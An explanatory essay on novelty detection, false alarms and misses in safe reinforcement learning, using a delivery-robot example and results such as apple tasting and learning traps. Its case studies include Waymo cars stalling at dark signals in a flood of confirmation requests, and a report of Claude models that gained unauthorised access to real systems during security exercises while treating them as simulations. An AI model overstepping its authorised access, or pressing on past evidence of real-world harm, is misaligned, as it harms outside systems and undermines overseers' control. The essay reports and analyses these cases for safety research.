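Suppose the log ends with a step onto the stair landing. Turning back from there is worth 0.5. The log has no example of driving forward, but the robot extrapolates from corridors and estimates its value at 0.9. A penalty of 0.6 lowers that to 0.3, so the robot turns back. If the detector fails to recognise driving forward as novel and the penalty is only 0.05, the value stays at 0.85 and the robot drives forward. The error then spreads to earlier steps. The corridor step leading to the landing now looks worth nearly 0.85, and the robot learns to head for the stairs from further and further away.

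### The robot at its gate

The losses are more immediate when the gate has a mentor to call. The trolley in the corridor sets off a false alarm, and the robot calls a technician, who takes three minutes to arrive. If the robot drives one step per second, and waiting carries the same penalty as driving, the call loses 1.80 in reward, as much as three deliveries earn, and also takes up the technician's time. If the robot just stops or turns round, the technician doesn't have to come, but the robot gathers no evidence that the corridor was safe, so nothing lowers the score before the next trip.

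When the gate misses the landing, the robot keeps driving at corridor speed towards what it estimates to be another 0.60, because its policy has learned that floors continue. Zollicoffer and colleagues write that after a change in the world, an agent may flounder without achieving anything, or it may put itself or others in harm's way. If the robot merely flounders, it loses some time but gains new data. If it ends up at the foot of the stairs, it is in a trap state and cannot use the data.

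| | Novelty attracts the robot | Novelty restrains the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarm** | It revisits a corridor it has already mapped. The visits themselves lower the score. | It stops or calls for help in a corridor it could have driven. Unless someone answers, the score may stay high. |
| **Miss** | It ignores a useful side corridor and keeps to the longer route. | It drives onto the landing under a policy learned in corridors. |

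A novelty-seeking robot tends to keep missing novelty it has wrongly dismissed as familiar, because it stays away from those places. It returns to places it has wrongly flagged as novel, so it can correct those errors. A restrained robot tends to keep its false alarms, because it avoids the places it has flagged. It does drive into places it has wrongly cleared, and it discovers those mistakes if it survives them.

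### Agents that use novelty both ways

E3, short for "Explicit Explore or Exploit", is older than R-max and uses one list of known states for both purposes. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), the agent starts by taking the action it has tried least often in its current state. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action there often enough. The agent then models only the known states and merges all others into a single absorbing state.

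Whenever the agent reaches a known state, it computes two plans. In the exploitation plan, the absorbing state gives a reward of 0, the minimum possible, so the agent would stay in known states. In the exploration plan, the absorbing state gives a reward of Rmax and all other states give 0, so the agent would leave the known states as quickly as possible. The agent follows the exploitation plan if it would yield close to the best possible reward, and otherwise follows the exploration plan.

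Kearns and Singh prove that either a plan that stays inside the known region has an expected return within α of the best policy's, or the exploration plan can leave the region with probability at least α/G, where G is the maximum return of any path. The best policy's expected return comes partly from paths that stay inside and partly from paths that leave. If staying inside falls short of the best by more than α, the paths that leave must contribute at least α to that return. Each path's return is at most G, so the best policy must leave with probability at least α/G, and the exploration plan can leave with at least that probability.

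Both plans depend on the same labels, so an error affects both. If a badly sampled state counts as known, the exploitation plan relies on a false estimate and the exploration plan doesn't send the agent back to improve it. If a familiar state counts as unknown, it drops out of the exploitation plan, but the exploration plan sends the agent there, which corrects the label. E3 can explore this way because Kearns and Singh, like Brafman and Tennenholtz, work mainly with environments where the agent can recover from early mistakes.

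If a curious robot also has a gate, and the bonus and the gate share a threshold, the robot has nowhere to explore on its own. Any place that scores above the threshold attracts it, but when it arrives the gate closes and it calls the technician. It can enter places that score below the threshold, but gets no bonus for doing so. For example, if the side corridor scores 0.8 and the landing 1.2, a robot with a shared threshold of 1 ignores the corridor and travels to the landing, where it has to stop. With a shared threshold of 0.7, it calls the technician at both. Separate thresholds work better. If the bonus applies only to scores between 0.5 and 1, and the gate closes above 1, the robot explores the corridor by itself and has no reason to seek out the landing.

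There is no reason to expect the same setting to be best for both the bonus and the gate. The designer weighs a few wasted trips against a shortcut worth 0.15 per delivery when setting the bonus, and the technician's time against the loss of the robot when setting the gate. Using two thresholds also assumes that places with scores between them are safe to explore, which can't be concluded from the score alone.

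Exploration bonuses and novelty penalties may even need differently built scores. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) took the score that Burda and colleagues had designed as an exploration bonus and used it as a penalty. It distinguished recorded actions from random ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks, but the resulting agents performed poorly. To find out why, the researchers trained a policy without reward, only to minimise the penalty. With most versions of the score, the policy failed, and sometimes it moved further from the recorded actions. The score identified novel actions but gave the policy no usable direction back to familiar ones. Combining state and action differently inside the fixed random network solved the problem. An exploring agent doesn't need a score that leads back to familiar actions, because the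 bonus only has to draw it towards novel ones.

Nikulin and colleagues also faced a trade-off between the two errors when choosing the size of the second network, which learns to imitate the first. It has to be large enough to bring its error on familiar data close to zero, or familiar actions will still be penalised. But when they made it larger than the first, it sometimes imitated well on unfamiliar actions too, so the detector missed them.

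### False alarms on the street: Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis there have a rule that refers some situations to a person, and the outage triggered it many times at once. This was not a test of an exploration gate, because the cars do not explore by trial and error and Waymo's published account mentions no novelty score.

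Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for a confirmation check. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. According to the company, the outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog that "in some cases" delayed the answers and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead signals. It gave the state regulator much the same explanation in January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

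More than 1,500 cars stalled, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a March 2026 hearing. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it has per car, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the delay came from waiting for an operator's answer.

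It is also uncertain how many of the requests were false alarms, because no published count separates them from the justified ones. The cars had a rule for dark signals and applied it thousands of times, which suggests that many of those that asked for confirmation could have gone ahead without it. Waymo's remedy also suggests this. The company describes the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early deployment. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that its product director, Chinmay Jain, told the hearing that Waymo can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out". Some of the requests were probably justified, though, because the loss of signals across a third of the city, with police directing traffic at some junctions, was a new situation even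 if each dark signal was familiar.

The case shows that the harm from a false alarm varies. One car waiting a minute for an answer is a nuisance. When a common cause sets off alarms across a fleet, the same few people have to answer every request, so each answer takes longer. Stopping is also a poor fallback in a traffic lane. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, which is compatible with a detector working as designed. We can't conclude from the case that the cars asked too often overall, because nobody knows how many of those that waited would have crossed badly. The remedy is also risky, because a car that has stopped asking at dark signals may fail to ask at a junction where a police officer's gestures contradict the four-way-stop rule.

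### Misses by AI agents: the Anthropic incidents of 2026

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. They treated an unfamiliar and consequential situation as one more simulated exercise. This misjudgement resembles a miss, although these were language models working on an assigned task, with no novelty score or gate. Anthropic says it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its proper scope.

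Anthropic compared how the models classed the evidence during the incidents and afterwards. Fresh copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, were shown each output from the incident separately, without the history, and classed 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated about 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%. An internal research model, which had spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, classed 31% of its evidence as real during the run. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence piece by piece classed 66% as real. When Anthropic reran that period of testing, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

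So the models could recognise the signs, but the context led them to read the signs differently. This may have been partly reasonable, since the fresh copies judged each output without the history that contained the false statement about internet access. But the assessment found that the bias grew with the model's activity. Shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to a harmful plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to about 88% of its answers to researchers' questions. Later in the run, that share fell close to zero. A gate that records every state it lets through could drift in a similar way, because each miss makes the next strange observation look more familiar.

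Better recognition alone did not stop the model. When researchers added evidence at one point in the run that the system was real, the share of cases in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of cases with or without the added evidence. In a gated agent, this would be a failure of the rule that acts on the detector's output, not of the detector itself. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet kept the model from its original route altogether, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

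In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. This was not a missed detection, so a perfect novelty detector would have made no difference unless something had also required the model to check its authorisation.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they wrote. AI graders classified most of the text behind the new figures, and the company is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that this scan had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found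 no others as severe. Anthropic selected these runs for the harm in them, so they can show how a miss develops over a long task but not how often models make one.

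## Why excessive caution does not correct itself

The two errors differ in the damage they do and in what a restrained robot learns from them. The robot gets evidence from a miss it survives, but none from a false alarm.

### One bad trip

Suppose the delivery robot's gate has a threshold of 1, and the robot adds a trip to its record only if the reward is within 0.20 of its best so far, a rule much like García and Fernández's. Its usual 40-step route earns 0.60. A technician steers it through the side corridor, which takes 25 steps and should earn 0.75, but a cleaner's cart blocks the way for another 70 steps.

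| Trip | Novelty score of the side corridor | What happens | Reward | Side corridor enters the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | The technician steers the robot through, and the cart delays it | 0.05 | No, the reward was too low |
| 2 | 1.4 | The gate closes and the robot takes the long route | 0.60 | No |
| 3 | 1.4 | The same | 0.60 | No |
| 100 | 1.4 | The same | 0.60 | No |

From trip 2 onwards the score is a false alarm, because the robot has already been through the corridor. The cart left on the first morning, but the robot cannot learn this from the long route. Over 100 trips it earns 59.45. If the cart had come on trip 2 instead, the first trip would have earned 0.75 and put the corridor in the record, and the total would have been 74.30. Compared with never meeting the cart, the robot loses 15.55 if the cart comes on trip 1 and 0.70 if it comes on trip 2.

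A gate that recorded every trip would have avoided this problem, but it would also have started to classify places as familiar even if the robot had barely avoided falling there.

A miss usually produces evidence at once. If the robot mistakes a steep ramp for an ordinary corridor, it slides back, loses 30 steps and has a reason to choose differently next time.

### Apple tasting

Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, gave one-sided feedback a mathematical form. A learner receives items one at a time, and each round has four steps:

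1. The environment presents an item that is either good or bad. In the hardest version, an adversary chooses it.
2. The learner accepts or rejects the item.
3. If it accepts, it learns whether the item was good. If it rejects, it learns nothing.
4. Accepting a bad item or rejecting a good one counts as one mistake, whether or not the learner finds out.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend. If the prediction is yes, the prisoner may stay in custody, and nobody learns whether it was right. For the robot, accepting an item means driving on, so rejecting a good item is an unnecessary halt, and accepting a bad one is driving on where its policy fails. "Good" and "bad" describe whether driving on would go well, so the two errors correspond to false alarms and misses only to the extent that novelty coincides with danger.

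The main bound starts from a learner that sees every label. Suppose this learner would make at most M₊ false acceptances and M₋ false rejections on any sequence that one of its candidate rules fits perfectly. To make it work with one-sided feedback, Long and colleagues let it accept a random share p of the items it would otherwise reject. Over T rounds, the mistakes come from three sources:

- The original learner's false acceptances add at most M₊.
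- The learner goes on rejecting good items until a test reveals the error. Each discovery takes about 1/p encounters, so these add about M₋/p.
- The tests themselves accept at most about pT bad items.

A small p leaves errors undiscovered for longer, and a large p accepts more bad items. The two balance at p = √(M₋/T), and the expected number of mistakes is then at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋).

With T = 10,000, M₊ = 10 and M₋ = 4, the learner tests 2% of its rejections and makes at most 410 mistakes. With full feedback it would make at most 14. If it never tested, one false belief could cause a mistake in nearly every round.

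No method can avoid this growth in general. If an adversary can force every learner with full feedback to make M₊ false acceptances or M₋ false rejections, then it can force any apple taster to make at least ½·min(½√(T·M₋), M₊) expected mistakes.

How many mistakes one-sided feedback adds depends on how common good items are, as two examples from Raman and colleagues illustrate. If exactly one variety out of infinitely many is good, a learner with full feedback needs only one mistake to identify it, but an apple taster's mistakes grow as √T. If exactly one variety is bad, the apple taster can accept everything until it tastes that one, so it makes at most one mistake. One-sided feedback therefore adds the most mistakes where most options are bad, which is also where rejecting by default makes the most sense.

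### Hot stoves and beehives

People and organisations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change, and researchers have usually attributed this to their character. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) proposed a different explanation, the hot stove effect. Denrell explains the mechanism in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. A learner that pursues what it rates highly and avoids what it rates poorly will correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. He extends the theory to learners who choose a poorly rated option less often but don't abandon it.

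*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) notes that researchers have found the basic effect, with a single unpredictable option, surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. Rich and Gureckis found clearer evidence in a task where the learner has to generalise. Their 101 participants played beekeepers and decided whether to harvest from hives with different varieties of bee. The bees varied in four features, and the quarter of varieties with a particular combination of two features were dangerous. Harvesting from friendly bees earned 2 cents, a sting cost 10 cents, and avoiding a hive earned nothing. One group learned what was in the hives it avoided, while the other received feedback only when it harvested.

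After 64 rounds, the participants took a test without feedback. Those who had received full feedback chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the others. Many in the second group had settled on a rule that used only one of the two features, so they avoided a whole class of friendly bees. The second group did not earn significantly less on average, however, partly because a few people with full feedback lowered their own earnings by harvesting almost everything.

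When Rich and Gureckis gave a simulated learner the same amount of feedback but spread it at random over the varieties, no lasting bias developed. The bias therefore came from which outcomes a learner saw, and more observations would not have helped if they had all come from hives it already trusted.

The order of experience matters too, as it did for the robot and the cart. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of*, learning traps, ran a similar task with 456 people, 96 learning rounds, and payoffs of +1 and −3. They measured how many people were using a one-feature rule in the final test:

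| Feedback and order of bees | Share using a one-feature rule |
|---|---|
| Full feedback, random order | 5.3% |
| Feedback only after approaching, random order | 21.3% |
| Feedback only after approaching, dangerous bees before one of the safe types | 42.7% |
| Feedback only after approaching, all safe types first | 28.9% |

An early loss doubled the share of people who fell into the trap. People who saw every safe type first were no less likely to fall into it than people who saw the types in random order, so good early experience does not reliably prevent it. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) likewise reports that people kept falling into the trap despite several interventions that should have helped.

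Willingness to explore seems to help. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and understood the task better, although exploring in such tasks can lead to greater losses.

The evidence from animals is less one-sided. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* considers animals whose surroundings people have changed rapidly. Some avoid things that would benefit them, and others approach or even prefer things that harm them. The paper argues that animals may struggle to correct either error through learning. An agent that survives a miss has evidence of its mistake, but it may still fail to learn the right lesson.

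### Fear that fades with uncertainty

Designers could try to make caution fade as the agent's surroundings become predictable. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in simulations and with people. Their simulated agent combines two learning systems. One weighs rewards and punishments together, while the other, modelled on fear, learns only from punishments and pushes the agent to withdraw. The fear system has weight ω in the agent's choices, and the other system has weight 1 − ω.

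The agent searched a grid for a goal worth 1, with painful squares worth −0.1 along the way. Raising a fixed ω to 0.5 reduced the total pain over 1,000 searches but made the searches longer. At 0.9 the agent had trouble finding the goal. Each search continued until the agent found it, so too much caution made the searches longer and also increased the total pain.

When ω instead followed a running average of the agent's prediction errors, the agent suffered almost as little pain as with ω fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 rather than near zero because 10% of its moves went astray at random. Noise that the agent cannot learn to predict keeps it cautious, just as the noisy TV keeps an agent cautious when its gate is based on prediction error.

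A second simulation shows how constant fear can block learning. A T-shaped maze had a reward of 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right, where the reward lay behind painful squares with penalties of at least 0.5. Without fear, the agent chose the two sides about equally often. As the fixed ω increased, the agent sampled the right side less and failed to learn the value of the squares leading to the larger reward.

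The evidence from people is weaker. In virtual reality, 28 participants made 240 choices between touching a jellyfish and withdrawing their hand, and a wrong choice could bring a mild electric shock. In the first half of the experiment, two of the four kinds of jellyfish gave shocks half the time whatever the participant did. In the second half, the right choice avoided shocks from these two kinds 80% of the time. Simple measures of choices and reaction times showed no significant effect, but a model in which fear varied with uncertainty fitted the data better than one with constant fear.

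Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so a stricter test would also have to increase it. Participants also saw the result when they withdrew, so the experiment provides little evidence about one-sided feedback. A robot that never enters the side corridor makes no prediction errors there. If it used a single fear weight for the whole building, its caution would fade everywhere, including at the stair landing, once its usual routes became predictable.

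### What each remedy risks

The apple-tasting remedy is to test a random sample of rejections. In the example with 10,000 rounds, a 2% rate means up to 200 tests. If each test carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the agent has about a 13% chance of surviving them all. The bound does not reflect this danger because it counts a fatal apple as one mistake, the same as a good apple thrown away. The agent could avoid the danger by asking a mentor about the sample instead, but 200 call-outs of three minutes each would take ten hours of a technician's time.

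*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proved that any class of rules learnable with one-sided feedback can be learned without random choices. For the case with one good variety, Raman and colleagues give a rule for revisiting old verdicts, in which the learner counts its rejections of each variety and accepts that variety once when the count reaches r. This leads to at most 1 + T/r + r mistakes, or 201 for T = 10,000 and r = 100. With r = 100, a robot using this rule would retry a place after avoiding it a hundred times. One visit to each place would be enough if the building never changed, but otherwise the robot would have to keep repeating the visits. Even a single visit to the stairs could destroy it.

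The agent can also learn from neighbouring states. After driving safely through the corridors on either side, the robot could lower the side corridor's score without entering it. But the same generalisation could make the landing look familiar, since its sensor readings resemble a corridor's. Generalisation can also spread caution, as when the beekeepers avoided friendly hives because of one shared feature. In Rich and Gureckis's simulations, the lasting bias disappeared when the learner could no longer shift its attention towards particular features, but the learner then took longer to learn which bees to avoid.

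Choosing a good order can make learning from neighbours safer. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that receives all n items at the start and decides which to judge next. Depending on the class of rules, its mistakes stay constant or grow no faster than log n, roughly as √n, or in proportion to n. Suppose a robot can climb every ramp up to some unknown slope. If it starts with the gentlest ramp and works upwards, it makes only one mistake, on the first ramp that is too steep. This works because ramps get harder gradually, so the robot probably just slides back down that ramp. At the edge of a stairway, however, the danger jumps from almost nothing to a fatal fall in a single step. Choosing the order also doesn't help much with the single good variety, where mistakes still grow roughly as √n.

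### What one test is worth

A lasting false alarm reduces the robot's reward on every later trip, so the total loss grows with the length of the run, as does the loss from a fatal fall. Suppose the robot has 1,000 deliveries left, each worth 0.60 by the long route or 0.75 through the side corridor, and entering the corridor for the first time carries a probability q of a fatal fall. If a false alarm would clear by itself after one more trip, entering now would gain only 0.15 and risk about 750, so it would be worthwhile only if q were below about 1 in 5,000. If the alarm would never clear, staying away yields 600 and entering yields an expected (1 − q)·750, so entering is better for any q below 20%.

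That limit applies when the only harm from a fall is the loss of future deliveries. If a fall also wrecks equipment or injures someone, and that harm is equivalent to losing 15,000 units of reward, the limit drops to just under 1%. One-sided feedback is therefore a strong argument against caution when only the agent's own reward is at stake, but a much weaker one when a miss could seriously harm others.

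Even where the argument is strong, it supports running a few deliberate tests rather than raising the threshold. A threshold high enough to open the side corridor would also open the stair landing on every trip, because the landing has a lower score. One more supervised drive through the corridor, this time without the cart, would add the corridor to the record and leave the landing closed.

Designers also need an estimate of q, and a cautious agent's own experience may exaggerate it. In Rich and Gureckis's beekeeping experiment, participants who received feedback only when they harvested thought on average that 35.8% of hives were dangerous, compared with 28.2% for those who received full feedback. The true figure was 25%. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

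## Why acting in an unrecognised state can be irreparable

A false alarm about the side corridor can last for years, but one supervised trip is enough to correct it. If the robot fails to recognise the stairs as unfamiliar and breaks in a fall, no such remedy exists. When a miss becomes irreparable depends on the kind of harm, and this can happen well before any damage is visible.

### Doomed before the damage

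Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues worked on the control of industrial plants. Their paper *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008) calls a transition fatal if its reward falls below a set safety limit. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that the agent will avoid a fatal transition from there. A state is critical if some policy can guarantee this, but at least one action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. The stair landing is critical because the robot can turn back there but can also drive over the edge.

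A simulated gas turbine shows how long after an error the damage can occur. More fuel produces more power but also strengthens a damaging vibration called humming. At each step the controller can raise the fuel level f by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it unchanged. The humming is then multiplied by about 2f, so it grows whenever f is above 0.5. The safety limit is a reward of −1.

A turbine with fuel at 0.9 and humming at 2 cannot avoid a fatal transition, whatever the controller does next. The reward in this state is nevertheless 3.11, more than twice the 1.17 that the best policy averages. If the controller cuts the fuel at every step, the humming climbs to 3.4, 5.4, 8.2 and 11.4, the rewards fall to 2.47, 1.44, −0.32 and −3.13, and the fourth step is fatal. If the humming had been at 0.7, cutting the fuel would have saved the turbine, but the reward would have been almost the same, at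 3.23.

If a detector first recognises this state as novel when the humming reaches 2, it is too late. The gate closes and the fallback takes over, but no safe action is left. The agent made its irreparable error when it entered the state, while its reward was excellent.

### Losing the way back

Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random moment can return to its starting state with probability at least δ. This definition covers errors that do no damage. The delivery robot can push doors but not pull them. If it pushes its way into an archive and the door swings shut behind it, the robot is undamaged and has made no fatal transition, but it cannot get out to make more deliveries.

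It can be hard to judge whether a way back exists in an unfamiliar place, and Moldovan and Abbeel give abstract examples of two mistakes, which I adapt here to the archive. The first is to assume that the robot can return because a way back exists. If a room has two exits, one to the lobby and one to the stairs, and the robot doesn't know which is which, it has only a 50% chance of choosing the way back. The second mistake is to plan with an average of the possibilities. Suppose the archive door either always opens from inside or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all pushes, so a robot that keeps pushing is almost sure to get out, but its real chance is 50% however often it pushes.

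A designer has to check both whether an action could cause damage and whether the agent could still get back afterwards. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tried each check alone on a rover exploring the terrain around a crater. Without the return check, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. The return check alone gave no protection, because the rover's model treated every state as reachable.

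Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, prefers the word "irreparable" to "irreversible" because somebody may be able to repair an error that the agent cannot reverse. If a technician can open the archive door in a minute, the agent is only delayed, but in a building that nobody visits it would stay trapped, so the harm from a miss there depends partly on who is nearby.

An error can also be irreparable without any trap, because the loss is too large to make up. If the robot can earn at most 1 per step, a loss of 5,000 takes at least 5,000 perfect steps to offset. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) distinguishes temporary losses from traps by how fast the loss grows. A temporary loss has to grow more slowly than the length of the run, so that its share of the total shrinks towards zero.

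### Heaven or Hell

Recognising that a state is novel doesn't tell the agent what to do there. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* illustrates this with two possible environments and two actions. In one environment, choosing action 1 first brings a reward of 1 at every later step, while choosing action 0 first brings nothing, forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that chooses wrongly at the first step can't recover in either environment. Plaut and colleagues use a similar example, which they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

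No learner can guarantee low regret in both environments. The agent has no evidence when it makes its first choice, so it picks action 1 with the same probability q in each. Over m steps, its expected reward is q·m if action 1 is right and (1 − q)·m if action 0 is right. One of these is at most m/2, whatever q is. An agent that knew the environment would earn m, so in at least one of the two environments the expected regret is at least m/2, which is half the available reward however long the run.

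A perfect novelty detector would make no difference when two actions are equally novel. Plaut gives the everyday example of a robot that learned to make coffee on work surfaces that were always clear, and then finds a vase in the way. The robot can't tell from its training whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral.

To escape, the agent needs a further assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions researchers have used into three groups: every error is recoverable, the agent knows enough about safety in advance, or the agent can ask for help. A gate with a fallback relies on advance knowledge that the fallback is safe. Suppose the agent in the two environments can also stop and collect 0.5 per step for certain. By stopping, it avoids Hell, but its regret is still m/2, the same as the expected regret from tossing a coin between Heaven and Hell. Expected regret therefore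 doesn't distinguish the safe stop from the coin toss, and designers who care about the difference also have to measure the chance of catastrophe.

Some definitions of regret avoid the problem by judging the agent only in the states it reaches. Under the version in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, choosing Hell counts as one wrong decision instead of m lost rewards, which seems fair to an agent that had no information. But even such a lenient standard can lead an agent to destruction.

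### An agent that has to try everything

An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between the reward it can expect and the best reward achievable from its current position shrinks to zero. A robot at the foot of the stairs passes this test. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that such an agent will meet disaster with probability 1 if three premises hold:

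1. The agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate.
2. In its actual environment, no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. They call this the No Heaven assumption.
3. Disaster stays within reach. Some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of k steps would cause disaster with probability of at least ε.

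Suppose the robot survives driving off the landing n times and then never does it again. A second building could be identical up to that point, except that attempt n + 1 would bring maximal reward forever. Since the robot never makes that attempt, it observes the same things in both buildings and behaves identically. In the second building it passes up a perfect future at every visit to the landing, so the gap never closes and the robot is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the first premise. The robot must therefore keep driving off the landing without end, and its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

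If the third premise fails, the agent is safe, but in a way that few designers would want. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent "incapacitated" when it has lost the ability to destroy itself, as when a robot is locked in a cupboard and cannot fall downstairs.

The argument depends mostly on requiring good performance in every computable environment, however absurd. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely but could not be certain without trying, and an asymptotically optimal agent would have to try. An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability may stop exploring instead. In one of the authors' examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one gives either 0 or 1. The risky action may start giving 1 at some unknown time or never, and the agent initially puts the probability of "never" at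 one half. It discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Trying the risky action once at the start has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the action still gives 0 at step 100, the probability of "never" has risen to 102/103, and another try has a value of at most about 0.46. The agent then stops exploring, possibly wrongly, since the risky action could have started giving 1 at step 101.

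A gate that stays shut at the landing violates the first premise in the same way. The designer gives up the guarantee that the robot will eventually find the best policy, in exchange for a chance that the robot survives. The theorem also doesn't specify when the disaster will happen. If ε is one in a billion and the situation recurs once a day, the robot will probably wear out before the disaster occurs.

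### Small risks over many steps

The factor (1 − ε)ⁿ matters over much shorter periods when a detector keeps missing dangerous states. If the robot survives each step with probability 1 − p, it survives T steps with probability (1 − p)ᵀ:

| Risk of catastrophe per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
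| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At one step per second, 1,000 steps take about 17 minutes. For a 99% chance of getting through an eight-hour day, the robot's risk per step must be at most about 1 in 2.9 million.

The steps don't have to be independent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* defines the risk at each step as the probability of catastrophe given that none has happened so far, so the survival chances can be multiplied by the chain rule of probability. This risk can change as the agent survives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the building contains a hazard that the detector always misses and that is fatal on one step in 100. Otherwise the building is harmless. The risk on the first step is 0.001, as in the middle row of the table, but the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 90%, not 37%, because each uneventful step makes it more likely that the hazard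 isn't there. If the detector instead fails at random, so that every step carries the same risk regardless of past survival, the table applies.

An agent that learns should become safer with time, but its chance of long-term survival depends on how quickly its risk falls. If its risk of destruction at step t is 0.1/t, it has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps and a 24% chance of surviving a million, and the chance keeps falling towards zero. If the risk is 0.1/t², the chance of survival never drops below 84%. The average risk per step approaches zero in both cases, but the agent has a nonzero chance of surviving indefinitely only if the sum of all its future risks is finite.

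### Commit or abstain

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a gated agent in a model without traps or a mentor, where the only danger is the size of a loss. Each of T rounds goes as follows:

1. The agent observes an input x, a list of numbers that describes its situation. Inputs come independently from one distribution.
2. If it abstains, it receives 0 and learns nothing about what would have happened otherwise.
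3. If it commits, it runs a policy that it learned earlier and receives a reward r(x), plus some random noise. The reward is never above 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

The origin, where every number in x is zero, represents the most familiar situation, and the distance from it, ‖x‖, is the novelty score. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing at the origin gives a positive reward, r(0) > 0, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Rewards are capped but losses are not, as is usually the case in high-stakes work. The robot can gain only so much from a delivery, while the losses from a crash have no obvious limit.

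The simplest example is r(x) = 1 − L·‖x‖. With L = 0.1, the reward for committing is 1 at the origin, 0 at a distance of 10 and −99 at a distance of 1,000. Regret is how much less reward the agent gets than one that knows r and commits only when the reward is positive.

### Committing whatever the novelty

Liaw and Plaut's first impossibility result concerns an agent that always commits in the first round, whatever the input. Many standard algorithms start this way, by trying every action once. The result needs inputs whose expected distance is infinite. For example, let the distance be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected distance, and there are infinitely many of them. The rest of the proof is short:

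1. The best choice in the first round earns at least 0, because abstaining is always possible.
2. Committing earns 1 − L·‖x‖, so the regret in that round is at least L·‖x‖ − 1.
3. Averaged over all inputs, this is at least L times the expected distance, minus 1, which is infinite.
4. Regret in later rounds is never negative, so nothing the agent does afterwards can bring the total down.

The same conclusion holds if the agent commits with a fixed probability or first abstains for a fixed number of rounds. Only an agent that takes the distance into account can avoid it.

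The infinite regret comes entirely from inputs that almost never occur. With L = 0.1, the first commitment loses more than 1,000 in only about one run in 8,000. A real sensor also has a limited range. If its readings stop at 2²⁰, about a million, the expected reward of that first commitment is −1.1 instead of minus infinity, and the theorem no longer applies. Checking novelty first is still worthwhile, because an agent that commits only at distances up to 8 earns about 0.58 in an average round, with or without a limit on the readings.

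### When every input is far away

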